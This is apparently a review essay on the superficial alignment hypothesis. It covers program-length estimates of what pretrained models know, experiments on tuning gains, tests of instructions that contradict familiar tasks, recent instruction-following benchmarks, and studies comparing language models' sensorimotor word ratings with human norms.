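A program that solves 90% of word problems with no outside help would presumably be very long, since it would have to cope with English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. If the program can use a model's weights θ for free, it may be much shorter. Its minimum length is then the conditional complexity

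C(T, d | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ d },

and the information that the model holds about the task is the difference,

I(T, d; θ) = C(T, d) − C(T, d | θ).

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T, d | θ) is small for many complex and useful tasks, even when d is high. Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for the best performance at each program length rather than setting thresholds for "small" and "high".

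No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. If a 4,000-bit program scores 70%, the shortest program that does so has at most 4,000 bits, and it may have far fewer. Upper bounds can't measure I(T, d; θ), which is the difference between two minimum lengths, because bounding both lengths from above doesn't determine the difference. The experiments therefore estimate only the conditional complexity.

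In practice, each program is a Python script with a file of data. The data can be a prompt, the weights of an adapter, or training examples on which the script tunes the model before answering. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in the script and the data, but not those in the model or standard software libraries. They compress text with the model, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

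Suppose a 3,000-bit script supplies a 200-token prompt containing two solved problems, and the model gives every token a probability of one half. Each token then takes 1 bit to encode, so the program is 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. As plain text, the prompt alone would take about 6,400 bits. Adapter weights usually take 16 bits each, so the smallest LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B is about 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes. The 13 numbers of Morris and colleagues take 208 bits, much less than the script that would load them. This count excludes the work of finding the program, including the training problems and computing time used to produce those 13 numbers.

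### What short programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. They used checkpoints from the end of each model's first pretraining stage, before midtraining, which are closer to true base models than the released Olmo 3 Base. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which asks for responses that follow checkable rules, such as using only lower-case letters. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

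| Program length | Result |
|---|---|
| 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | Olmo 3 7B, translation: BLEU rises from 22.6 to 34.4 |
| 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K: 72.2% correct |
| 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K: 78.4% correct |
| Just over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) | All three models, IFEval: best scores found |
| 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | SmolLM3, GSM8K: best score found, 58.4% |

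Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. The shortest script took 2,080 bits, which left less than 300 bytes for data in the 4,358-bit program. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo 3 32B must already have been able to do most of this mathematics. The 151-kilobyte program is roughly 275 times as long and adds only 6 points. SmolLM3 is an exception, since it reached its best score only with programs about as large as the model itself.

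The researchers also compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained checkpoint reached 67.6%. On IFEval, the best scores were 26.6% with random weights and 68.5% with the pretrained checkpoint. A model can obey some IFEval rules, such as avoiding commas, by accident. The pretrained checkpoint needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, which covers instruction tuning and the stages that follow it, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it.

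The researchers note that post-training for both model families included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained weights already contained some of the information that a program had to supply to the pretrained checkpoint. Midtraining also came between the two checkpoints, and for SmolLM3 it used 3.2 trillion tokens. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% at the pretrained checkpoint to 82.8% at the post-trained one. No program raised the pretrained checkpoint's score to 82.8%, even when the researchers retuned every weight on 395,000 examples. For this small model, at least, later training seems to have added more than a choice of format, although much of the gain may have come from midtraining.

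### Tasks that keep improving with more tuning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that the evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from chat, where style counts for a lot. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

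P = a · D^(1/b).

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the fitted curve was score = 19.47 × D^(1/7.66), where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. It predicts 36% correct after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by about 1.09. On coding, the same model gained only about 3% per doubling. GPT-4o classified the models' mistakes, and formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

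They also tuned Llama-3-8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, compared with 46.5% for the mathematics-tuned model. Yet GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's own comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time. This is a serious problem for the chat evidence, including the AlpacaEval comparisons, because a judge that rewards style will make tuning look superficial.

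Another experiment gave models a recent news event in the prompt and asked a question that required one further step, such as naming the father of a chart-topping singer. The base model answered 34% correctly, a version tuned on LIMA 48%, and a version tuned on multi-step questions 71%. General practice at answering explains part of the gain, but most of it required training on multi-step questions. That training may have taught the model to reason better, or only to write out the intermediate step, which would be a change of format that greatly affects accuracy.

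Lambert also calls the hypothesis wrong, although he agrees that the base model determines most of what a finished model can do. He says reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, after which it scores higher on a wide range of reasoning tests. He adds that this training takes a growing share of computing. For DeepSeek R1, it used 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. But the computing time needed to find an update doesn't measure the update's size, and Morris and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to find their 13 numbers.

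Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer some support for Lambert's view in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*. They repeated the token-by-token comparison with a model trained to reason at length. Ordinary tuned models increasingly agree with their base models as a response goes on. The reasoning model kept disagreeing with a smaller base model at about 30% of positions, mostly over words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences. "Wait" can start a check that changes the answer, even though these words look like matters of style.

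Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the critics read the hypothesis as a claim that performance stops improving after a few examples. Under their own version, which includes the performance level d, the last few points on a task may take any amount of information. Steady improvement over 7,500 examples is compatible with a small program, because their full set of GSM8K training data compresses to about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. But the hypothesis is very hard to refute because it puts no numbers on "many" tasks, "small" programs or "high" performance.

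The verdict depends on how "superficial" is defined. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a change to the model's output layer can achieve, and finds that this leaves a gap on mathematics and on a test of truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason for this restriction. When they tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate.

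### Base models that beat tuned ones

If the abilities come from pretraining, base models should do well on hard tasks when the test suits them. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K without sample solutions, Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of problems before tuning and 58.2% after. Kimi-K2, the largest model, solved 98.9% before and 67.6% after. With eight sample solutions in the prompt, the tuned versions rose to 91.5% and 95.8%, only 2 to 4 points behind the base models.

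The large gap probably comes more from how the models were tested than from the models themselves. Munjal and colleagues made each base model start its 20 attempts with different first tokens, so the attempts varied. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable token and so gives almost the same answer every time. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. If all 20 attempts are identical, the chance stays at 30%. The tuned models also had to write their answers in JSON, a strict data format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text. Munjal and colleagues left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

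Most base models also came out ahead on medical calculations, but these results call for similar caution. Two different base models with 3 billion parameters have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests a mistake in the data.

Munjal and colleagues also tested tuned models on competition-style problems altered so that a familiar solution no longer works. Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3% and Llama3-70B from 59.8% to 22.2%. The models may have memorised solution templates, but the altered problems may also be harder. These results cover only tuned models, so they don't show whether tuning caused the weakness. The study does support the claim that large base models can produce correct solutions to nearly all school mathematics problems, given enough varied attempts.

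### Why a small update need not be a shallow one

Adapting a pretrained model can take little information even when the task involves a concept rather than a surface pattern. Suppose the model can already do about a million different things. Picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The number of bits is the same whether the choice is a format, such as replying with a single digit, or a concept, such as how much an action involves the foot.

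Morris and colleagues' update is only 208 bits, so it can't store even one bit about each of the 1,319 answers in the GSM8K test. The knowledge that solves those problems has to be in the pretrained weights. That knowledge could include memorised solutions, since GSM8K has been public since 2021.

A large update, however, can be entirely shallow. A program could store the foot rating of all 39,707 words in the Lancaster norms, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 5, without containing any concept of feet. Each rating takes at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so the whole table would take up to 103,000 bits. That is more than 20 times the length of the program with which Olmo 3 32B solved 72% of GSM8K.

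A short program also doesn't prove that the model had the concept beforehand. The rules of a new card game fit on one page, but a model that learns to play from them has built something new out of parts it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes accessible behaviours more likely from training that extends what a model can do at all. Supervised tuning can extend what a model can do if its examples are good enough, while reinforcement learning may only make accessible behaviours more likely. To tell the two effects apart, researchers need to know what the model could do before training, which they can't determine from the length of the update.

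## Instructions that contradict a familiar task

Most instructions call for the answer that a tuned model would give anyway. When a model correctly labels a film review as positive, it may have used the instruction or only recognised the kind of prompt. To tell these apart, researchers keep the review the same and ask for the opposite sentiment. The model will change its answer only if it is following the instruction. Renaming the rating scale in the "kick" example works the same way. Unlike the experiments with false training examples, these tests change only the request, not the model's weights.

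### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina tested tuned Qwen3.5 models on three familiar tasks. They told the models to choose a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, label short texts with the opposite sentiment, and give double the correct answer to arithmetic problems. Each task had three datasets, and each conflicting instruction had three wordings. The models also attempted every item with an ordinary instruction.

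The main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, or IFFR. Among the items that a model solves under the ordinary instruction, it is the share on which the model still gives the standard answer under the conflicting one:

IFFR = P(conflicting-instruction answer = y | ordinary-instruction answer = y),

where y is the correct answer to the original question.

Suppose a model solves eight of ten questions under the ordinary instruction. When told to choose wrong options, it still picks the correct one on six of those eight, and also on one of the two it had missed. Its IFFR is 6/8, or 75%. The two missed questions don't count, because a model that can't solve a question can choose a wrong option without following the instruction. A weaker model that solves only four questions and repeats three of those answers would also have an IFFR of 75%. But it would seem to follow the conflicting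 instruction better if we only counted correct answers under that instruction (three out of ten, against seven).

The table gives results for four of the nine datasets. RACE-Middle tests reading comprehension, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, FinancialPhraseBank has sentences from financial news, and MultiArith has arithmetic word problems.

| Model size (parameters) | RACE-Middle, ordinary accuracy | RACE-Middle, IFFR | ARC-Challenge, IFFR | FinancialPhraseBank, IFFR | MultiArith, IFFR |
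|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.15% | 95.72% | 79.75% | 97.67% | 60.69% |
| 2 billion | 81.11% | 97.97% | 92.06% | 94.06% | 21.51% |
| 4 billion | 90.62% | 80.74% | 36.06% | 32.54% | 19.91% |
| 9 billion | 92.76% | 25.09% | 20.06% | 57.29% | 5.19% |
| 27 billion | 95.01% | 4.15% | 0.53% | 2.38% | 17.73% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | – |

The smallest model could do the reading task fairly well but almost never gave a wrong answer when asked to, while the largest nearly always did. The 9-billion-parameter model is harder to judge because its IFFR of 25.09% on RACE-Middle is about what random picking would produce, which is no evidence that it was avoiding the right option. A rate of 4.15% is good evidence, because a model has to work out the right option to avoid it that consistently.

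The 9-billion-parameter model's results also varied greatly with wording. On FinancialPhraseBank, its rate averaged 57% across the three wordings with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the rate must have been below 10% for one wording and above 80% for another. A model with a firm concept of "the opposite sentiment" shouldn't depend so heavily on how the user phrases the request. For the largest model, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

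MultiArith is the main exception to the fall in the rate with model size. The rate rose from 5.19% at 9 billion parameters to 17.73% at 27 billion, although the larger model solved more of the problems under the ordinary instruction (97% against 78%). Farajidizaji and Raina think the largest model sometimes goes back to the familiar form of the task. Its rates on the other two arithmetic datasets were 5.61% and 1.41%, so the problem may be specific to this set of 180 items. The smaller models' low rates on MultiArith are also weak evidence that they followed the changed instruction, because the IFFR counts only exact repetitions of the original answer. A model that tries to double 12 and returns 31 is not counted as failing. The 2-billion-parameter model also solved only about 11 problems under the ordinary instruction, so its rate is based on very few items.

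### Ignored or outweighed

The results for the largest model count against a simple version of surface alignment, in which the kind of prompt determines the answer. But they do not show that instruction tuning taught the model to follow unusual requests, because Farajidizaji and Raina tested no base models, and *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found that large models can already follow swapped labels during pretraining.

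The small models may fail because their activations contain almost no information about the word "incorrect" in the instruction, or because the usual answer influences the output more strongly than that information does. Suppose a model given the ordinary instruction assigns a score of 6 to the correct option, B, and 2 to the next-highest option. If the conflicting instruction lowers B's score to 3, the model has picked up something about the request but still answers B. The IFFR would be the same if the scores had not changed.

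The test design may have made such failures more common. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the researchers ran each prompt through the network once and took the permitted answer with the highest score. This rules out invalid answers, but the model has to find the right answer and then select a different one without writing anything down. The researchers also turned off the models' thinking mode. In the arithmetic task, the models wrote a full response, but the researchers told them not to explain it.

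Models that reason in writing do better on a similar task. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gave models sets of easy questions and told them to get a certain number wrong. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 22% in English and 20% in Chinese, while the version trained to reason scored 58% and 95%. The two versions also differ in their training, so the written reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

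Studies of activations make it plausible that habit can outweigh information a model has represented. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) put examples with false labels in the prompt and read off a prediction from each layer. The early layers predicted about as well as they did with true labels, but the later layers moved towards the false pattern. On all but one dataset, the first 16 layers of GPT-J, an older model, were more accurate on their own than the full network. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. When models with 8 and 9 billion parameters were told to answer truthfully or deceptively, probes on layers near the middle of the network could predict whether the models would output "True" or "False". The paper argues that the facts stay represented while later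 layers favour the instructed answer. Neither study examined the small Qwen models, so why they failed remains unknown.

### Changing the form of the answer

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, separated knowledge from instruction following in a different way. They gave models multiple-choice questions and told them to change the correct answer, such as by printing its text in capital letters or adding one to a numerical answer. The models could write out their reasoning first. If the right answer is "Paris" and the instruction is to use capital letters, "Paris" is an instruction error, "ROME" is a knowledge error, and "Rome" is both.

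Every model did much worse than when it only had to give the letter of the right option. GPT-4o's score fell by 36% on average and Llama-3.1-405B's by 41%, while some models with 3 billion parameters or fewer lost over 80%. Size helped even among models with similar knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.75 with letters and lost 53% of that score, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.81 and lost 37%. The most capable models made fewer knowledge errors but still made many instruction errors.

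Some of these requests require skill beyond following instructions. Spelling an answer backwards, for example, is hard for a model that reads text as tokens rather than letters. A fairer test is an instruction that doesn't apply, such as one to add one to any numerical answer when the answer is a word. The model only has to print the answer unchanged, yet such instructions generally lowered scores by 5 to 20%. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, responded to the instruction but did not apply its condition correctly.

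### An instruction against a pattern

The competing habit can also come from the conversation itself. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told models to answer every question in a set way, such as with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 exchanges in which the assistant had answered "EU" instead, and asked a new question. The study covered 13 models and 16 instructions, but only three models received all 16.

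When models were instructed to produce a fixed word or sentence, average compliance ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. For tasks such as translating the question or writing code in a given language, it ranged from 4% to 70%. Compliance with the fixed-output instructions did not correlate significantly with scores on a difficult science test or on a benchmark of instruction following. Qwen3 235B did no better than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, so the improvement with size that Farajidizaji and Raina found does not extend to every kind of conflict.

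Camassa and Shiller suspected that varied answers were harder to override than repeated ones, and tested this on three models. Average compliance was 43% for labelling each question as science or humanities, which requires reading the question but produces a one-word answer. This was close to the 39% for always answering "USA". Compliance was 57% and 69% for two versions of writing a few sentences about a random animal or place, where the answers vary but the question can be ignored. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and did best with the fixed word. Camassa and Shiller think that attention heads copy single-word patterns especially easily, and that tests with fixed outputs may underestimate how well models follow instructions in ordinary conversations.

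Compliance also depended on what the instruction said. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when the instruction agreed with the model's training, as with "The earth is round", and the pattern contradicted it. It complied 6% of the time when the pattern agreed with the model's training and the instruction contradicted it.

Reasoning in writing raised GPT-5.2's compliance on the varied tasks from 57% to 92%, and that of Hermes-4 70B from 4% to 60%. In one failure, Hermes-4 followed the instruction in its reasoning, writing that the response should be "USA", but then answered "EU". Another failure looks less like habit, because the model concluded after 43 translations into French that a user who had asked for Russian must have made a mistake. People also treat earlier turns as evidence of what someone wants. When Camassa and Shiller told six models that the earlier answers were artificial,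 five complied more often.

They also compared three stages in the training of OLMo 3.1 32B. After instruction tuning alone, average compliance was 4% for both fixed outputs and varied tasks. Preference tuning raised it to 11% for fixed outputs and 22% for varied tasks, and reinforcement learning did not raise it further. Most of this model's limited resistance to the pattern therefore came from preference tuning rather than instruction tuning.

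### Whether more tuning improves compliance

If instruction tuning taught models to follow instructions in general, it should make them better at obeying simple rules that a program can check. In *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, Zou (2026) trained LoRA adapters on instruction data and tested the resulting models on IFEval. In the most striking case, the share of prompts on which the model obeyed every rule fell from 25.0% to 14.3%, while its score on a set of numerical problems rose from 13.3% to 63.2%. Zou speculates that tuning made the form of the answers more regular, which would help on the numerical test without making the model obey more rules.

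The drop on IFEval may be as small as three prompts. Zou probably used a small subset of the benchmark, because no number of successes out of the full 541 prompts rounds to 14.3%. The two scores match 7 and 4 successes out of 28 prompts.

Repeated runs give somewhat better evidence. Across five runs with Qwen3-8B, scores on numerical problems rose by about 51 percentage points more than scores on IFEval, on average. That difference can be large even if compliance improves a little, so it doesn't prove that tuning did harm. For one combination of model and settings, the difference was slightly negative. The instruction adapter also improved results on FollowBench, which tests a broader range of constraints. Some of the models had already been instruction-tuned before Zou added an adapter. The study supports the modest conclusion that further training on instructions does not reliably improve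 compliance with checkable rules.

### The strongest current models

Recent benchmarks mostly test whether models obey unusual rules about format and procedure, rather than whether they can reverse a familiar answer. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) studied models as coding agents. They identified rules that opposed a model's default behaviour by rerunning tasks without particular rules, and used their own judgement where they lacked such evidence. All 12 models did worse on the opposing rules than on the whole set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, obeyed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of the opposing ones. The whole set includes the opposing rules, which make up just over half of the scored cases, so the average gap between the opposing rules and the rest is about twice as large, at roughly 12 points.

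*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defined the default separately for each model and question. If a model's answer without the instruction contains a bulleted list, an instruction to avoid lists requires a change, but a model that already wrote plain paragraphs can comply without changing anything. A change counted only if the model made it under every version of the instruction that required it. Kimi K3, the best of ten models, did this for 80% of single features and 50% of sets of three. These rates probably understate ordinary performance, since the researchers removed the easiest instructions.

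*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on office work, using simulated services such as email and calendars. It adds instructions about how to do the work, such as sending a text message after replying to an email. Across 12 models, 30.6% of the failed attempts at these tasks produced the right result but broke an instruction. The figure is high partly because annotators chose instructions that made a strong model fail. Failure rates also varied by model and type of instruction. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about when to ask the user for clarification, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest failure rate in all nine categories.

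## Rating words by hand, foot, mouth, head and torso

A model can follow an instruction while having learned little about its subject. For example, when asked to rate from 0 to 5 how much "kick" involves the foot, it may give a valid number that has nothing to do with feet. Sensorimotor norms let researchers compare a model's ratings with those of thousands of people. Several groups have used these norms to study what language models have learned about bodies, and one has tuned a model on the human ratings.

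### What people rated

Lynott and colleagues asked 3,500 people to rate words on six senses (touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and sensations inside the body) and five body parts (hand or arm, foot or leg, mouth or throat, torso, and the head apart from the mouth). The scales ran from 0, "not at all", to 5, "greatly". Raters could choose "don't know" for unfamiliar words, and each question about a body part came with a picture of the body. Averaging the answers gives every word a profile of 11 numbers. *Sensorimotor distance*, which uses these profiles to measure how similar words are, reports 12.3 million individual ratings and high reliability on all 11 scales.

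Average ratings are reliable even where individual raters disagree, and raters disagree more about body parts than about senses. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, the typical rank correlation between one rater and the average of the others was 0.64 for senses but only 0.47 for body parts. A model could therefore match individual raters less well on body parts simply because the raters agree less with each other. The same study found that ratings of a word on its own probably reflect its dominant meaning. The ratings for "table", for example, fit a wooden table better than a data table.

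### Where models differ most from people

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models rated words on the 11 Lancaster scales and on seven others that mention no sense or body part, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Because the models kept answering that they had no body, the researchers changed the human instructions to ask how "human beings" experience each word. They also replaced the pictures of body parts with a written description, since two of the models couldn't process images. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), a similar evaluation, left out the body-part ratings because of those pictures.

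For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues compared the model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between pairs of people. In 16 of 28 cases on the seven scales unrelated to the senses or body, they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. This fell to 4 of 24 cases for the senses and 2 of 20 for body parts. People agree less about actions, but that can't explain the drop because the comparison already accounts for it.

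All six successes on senses and body parts came from GPT-4. Its hand and arm ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human averages, and they agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than those people agreed with each other. A language model can therefore learn a lot about hands without physical experience of them. The other three models fell short of human agreement on every body part.

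Xu and colleagues suggest that texts may describe movement less often than other features, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Tuning a model on human ratings can help separate these explanations. A few thousand ratings can't give a model a body, so if tuning on them brings its ratings of new words much closer to people's, the model must already have had much of the relevant information.

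### Tuning a model on ratings

Wu and colleagues ran this experiment with GPT-4o-mini. They tuned one copy on English ratings of 2,358 words on all 11 scales, which gave 25,938 training items. They tuned a second on ratings of 2,358 Dutch words, but only on the six sensory scales, because the Dutch norms have no ratings for body parts. They tuned a third on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception.

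Their main measure was representational similarity analysis, which tests whether words with similar ratings in one set also have similar ratings in the other. Suppose people rate "kick" 5 for foot, 1 for hand and 0 for mouth, written (5, 1, 0), and rate "walk" (4, 1, 0) and "chew" (0, 1, 5). The distance between two words is the square root of the summed squared differences between their ratings, so "kick" is 1 from "walk" and √(25 + 0 + 25), or about 7.1, from "chew".

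Model A halves every human rating and adds 2, which gives (4.5, 2.5, 2), (4, 2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5, 4.5). Model B gives (3, 3, 3), (3, 4, 1) and (3, 3, 4). The table shows the distances, with their ranks in brackets.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| kick – walk | 1.0 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 2.2 (2) |
| walk – chew | 6.4 (2) | 3.2 (2) | 3.2 (3) |
| kick – chew | 7.1 (3) | 3.5 (3) | 1.0 (1) |

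The last step is to correlate the ranks. With n pairs and a rank difference of d for each, and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Model A has the same ranks as people, so its score is 1, although nearly all its ratings are wrong. Model B puts "kick" closest to "chew", and its rank differences are 1, 1 and −2, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Wu and colleagues did this for 1,572 test words, or about 1.2 million pairs, after standardising the ratings. They used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two profiles instead of the gaps between their numbers.

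On the English test words, the untuned model scored 0.192. English tuning raised this to 0.724, and Dutch tuning raised it to 0.577, about 72% of the gain from English tuning. Dutch tuning also raised the score on the five body-part scales from 0.105 to 0.345, although the Dutch data didn't cover those scales. Tuning on questions had almost no effect on the ratings.

### How far the tuning transferred

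Wu and colleagues built their data in a way that makes it unlikely that the Dutch training words included translations of the English test words. Such overlap would make the transfer from Dutch to English mean little. They translated Dutch words into English and back, and kept only the words that came back unchanged. They then split the data by translation pair, so that a Dutch word and its English translation were in the same set. Two Dutch words are also unlikely to share an English translation, because the English word would normally translate back to only one of them. However, the training set could still contain words closely related to a test word, and GPT-4o-mini may have seen the published English norms in pretraining.

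Memorised strings therefore can't explain the result, and the gain must depend on something that Dutch and English words share inside the model. But this was a narrow test of transfer to another language, because only the word being rated was in Dutch. The rest of the prompt was in English and asked the model to answer as a native speaker of Dutch. The instructions, the scale and the answer format stayed the same.

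The gain on untrained body parts is also less than it may seem, because some body parts have a closely related sense. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* found that words with high taste ratings tended to have high mouth and throat ratings. A model that learned to rate taste better could improve on the mouth scale by giving similar answers to both questions. Learning to rate touch could improve hand ratings in the same way. The foot is a better test because no sense is as closely related to it.

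The failure to transfer from questions to ratings may not be evidence for surface alignment, because the two tasks differ in content as well as format. The questions came from *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They cover, for example, whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with hands behind the back, the hue of burgundy, and which of two ways to cook fish is louder. Someone could get better at all of these without changing their mind about how much "kick" involves the foot. Training also used far fewer questions than ratings. A fairer test would be to train the model on questions such as "Which body part do you kick with?" and then ask it for ratings of the same kinds of action.

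Yang and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o-mini on their questions, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 58% to 79%. On questions about the body, it rose from 47.83% to 65.22%. These percentages match 22 and 30 correct answers out of 46, so the gain may be only eight questions. The largest gain was on the attributes of colours, where the tuned model answered every question correctly and people scored 66%. The model probably learned how the question writers chose their answers, since it beat people by so much on questions about how colours look.

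### Which gains could come from rescaling

Tuning might improve a model's ratings just by teaching it how people use the scale. If a model always answers one point too high, it can learn to subtract one without learning anything about the words. How much this would help depends on how the ratings are scored.

Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy for single words, as similarity = 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the model's profile and the human one. A model that is exactly one point too high on all 11 scales has d = √11, or about 3.3, and a similarity of 0.23. Subtracting one point from every rating raises the similarity to 1. GPT-4o-mini does tend to rate too high. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* that its average for touch was 2.81, against 1.21 for people, and that its averages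 for the other five senses were also too high. Rescaling alone could therefore produce much of any gain in word-level similarity.

Subtracting one from every answer can't improve rank correlation on a single scale, because the words stay in the same order. It would also leave the similarity analysis unchanged if Wu and colleagues standardised each scale separately, as their description suggests. Uneven changes, such as turning every 4 into a 5, could alter that analysis a little, but hardly enough to raise the score from 0.192 to 0.724. The tuned model must have distinguished between words in ways that its earlier answers did not.

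The model may have been able to make these distinctions before tuning. An untuned model that answers only in whole numbers gives many words the same rating, even if it assigns a much higher probability to 5 for "kick" than for "walk". Human averages have decimals, and a model trained on them may learn to give finer answers. This change of format would raise the correlations by revealing information the model already had.

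Lee and colleagues' results make this more plausible. They used the same version of GPT-4o-mini without tuning, gave it the full human instructions and averaged ten answers per word. Its visual ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.332, compared with the −0.08 that Wu and colleagues report. The two studies used different words, so the prompt and the averaging may not account for the whole difference. But an untuned score that varies this much is a poor baseline, and a better prompt might produce part of the gain from tuning. Untuned GPT-4's ratings on the same visual scale correlated with human ratings at 0.690, almost matching the correlation of 0.696 between two groups of ten people.

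Wu and colleagues also give two different correlations for the untuned model on the hand scale, 0.51 and 0.14. One is probably an error, or comes from a set of words that the paper does not describe. Different languages are unlikely to explain the gap, because the Dutch norms have no hand scale. Random variation is also unlikely, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers nearly the same each time. Tuning may therefore have improved the hand ratings a lot or only a little, and this experiment doesn't show which.

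### Ratings are not activations

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on ratings steers the model's internal representations towards human ones and reorganises them rather than merely refining them. Their data can't show this, because they applied representational similarity analysis, which researchers often use on activations, to the numbers that the model printed. They tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which returns text, not activations.

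Tuning could produce the same change in ratings by changing only how the model maps a word's representation to a rating, leaving the representation itself unchanged. *Words that make SENSE*, for example, trains a mapping from existing word embeddings to the 11 Lancaster scales for more than 34,000 words. The mapping can learn to predict that "kick" involves the foot without changing the word's embedding. Tuning could build a similar mapping in the later layers of a language model. The tuning experiment also started from a finished chat model, so it can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

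The transfer results fit this explanation fairly well. The improvement carried over to new words, another language and, to some extent, new body parts when the prompt format stayed the same, but it almost disappeared when the format changed between questions and ratings. The tuned model's answers depended on what the words meant, so it was not just producing plausible digits. But Wu and colleagues have not shown that tuning gave it a concept that works across formats.

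### Asking for properties instead of ratings

A rating task specifies which feature the model should consider. In a less directive task, the model gets a word and lists any properties associated with it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave this task to 21 instruction-tuned models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It asked for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns taken from an earlier study of people. The prompt gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as the properties for an example word, "sympathy".

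Another language model then sorted the properties into four categories. "Hug" is sensorimotor, "friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state and "sun" is a verbal association. Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of each word's properties in each category, correlated the models' shares with human ones across all the words, and averaged the correlations over the categories. The best model's average was about 0.38. They estimate that the correlation between two groups of people would be 0.97. In a second study, with different words and categories, the figures were 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for people.

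The models relied too much on verbal associations, or words that go together. These made up 45% of GPT-5.4's properties but only 26% of people's. Internal states such as emotions made up 14% of GPT-5.4's properties and 33% of people's. The models produced about the same share of sensorimotor properties as people did, but often for different words.

The same models did much better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. Each scale measured how strongly they related a word to something such as colour, emotion or their own movement.

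| Model | Listing properties | All 14 ratings | Five sensory ratings | Self-motion rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 | 0.839 | 0.583 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 | 0.883 | 0.119 |
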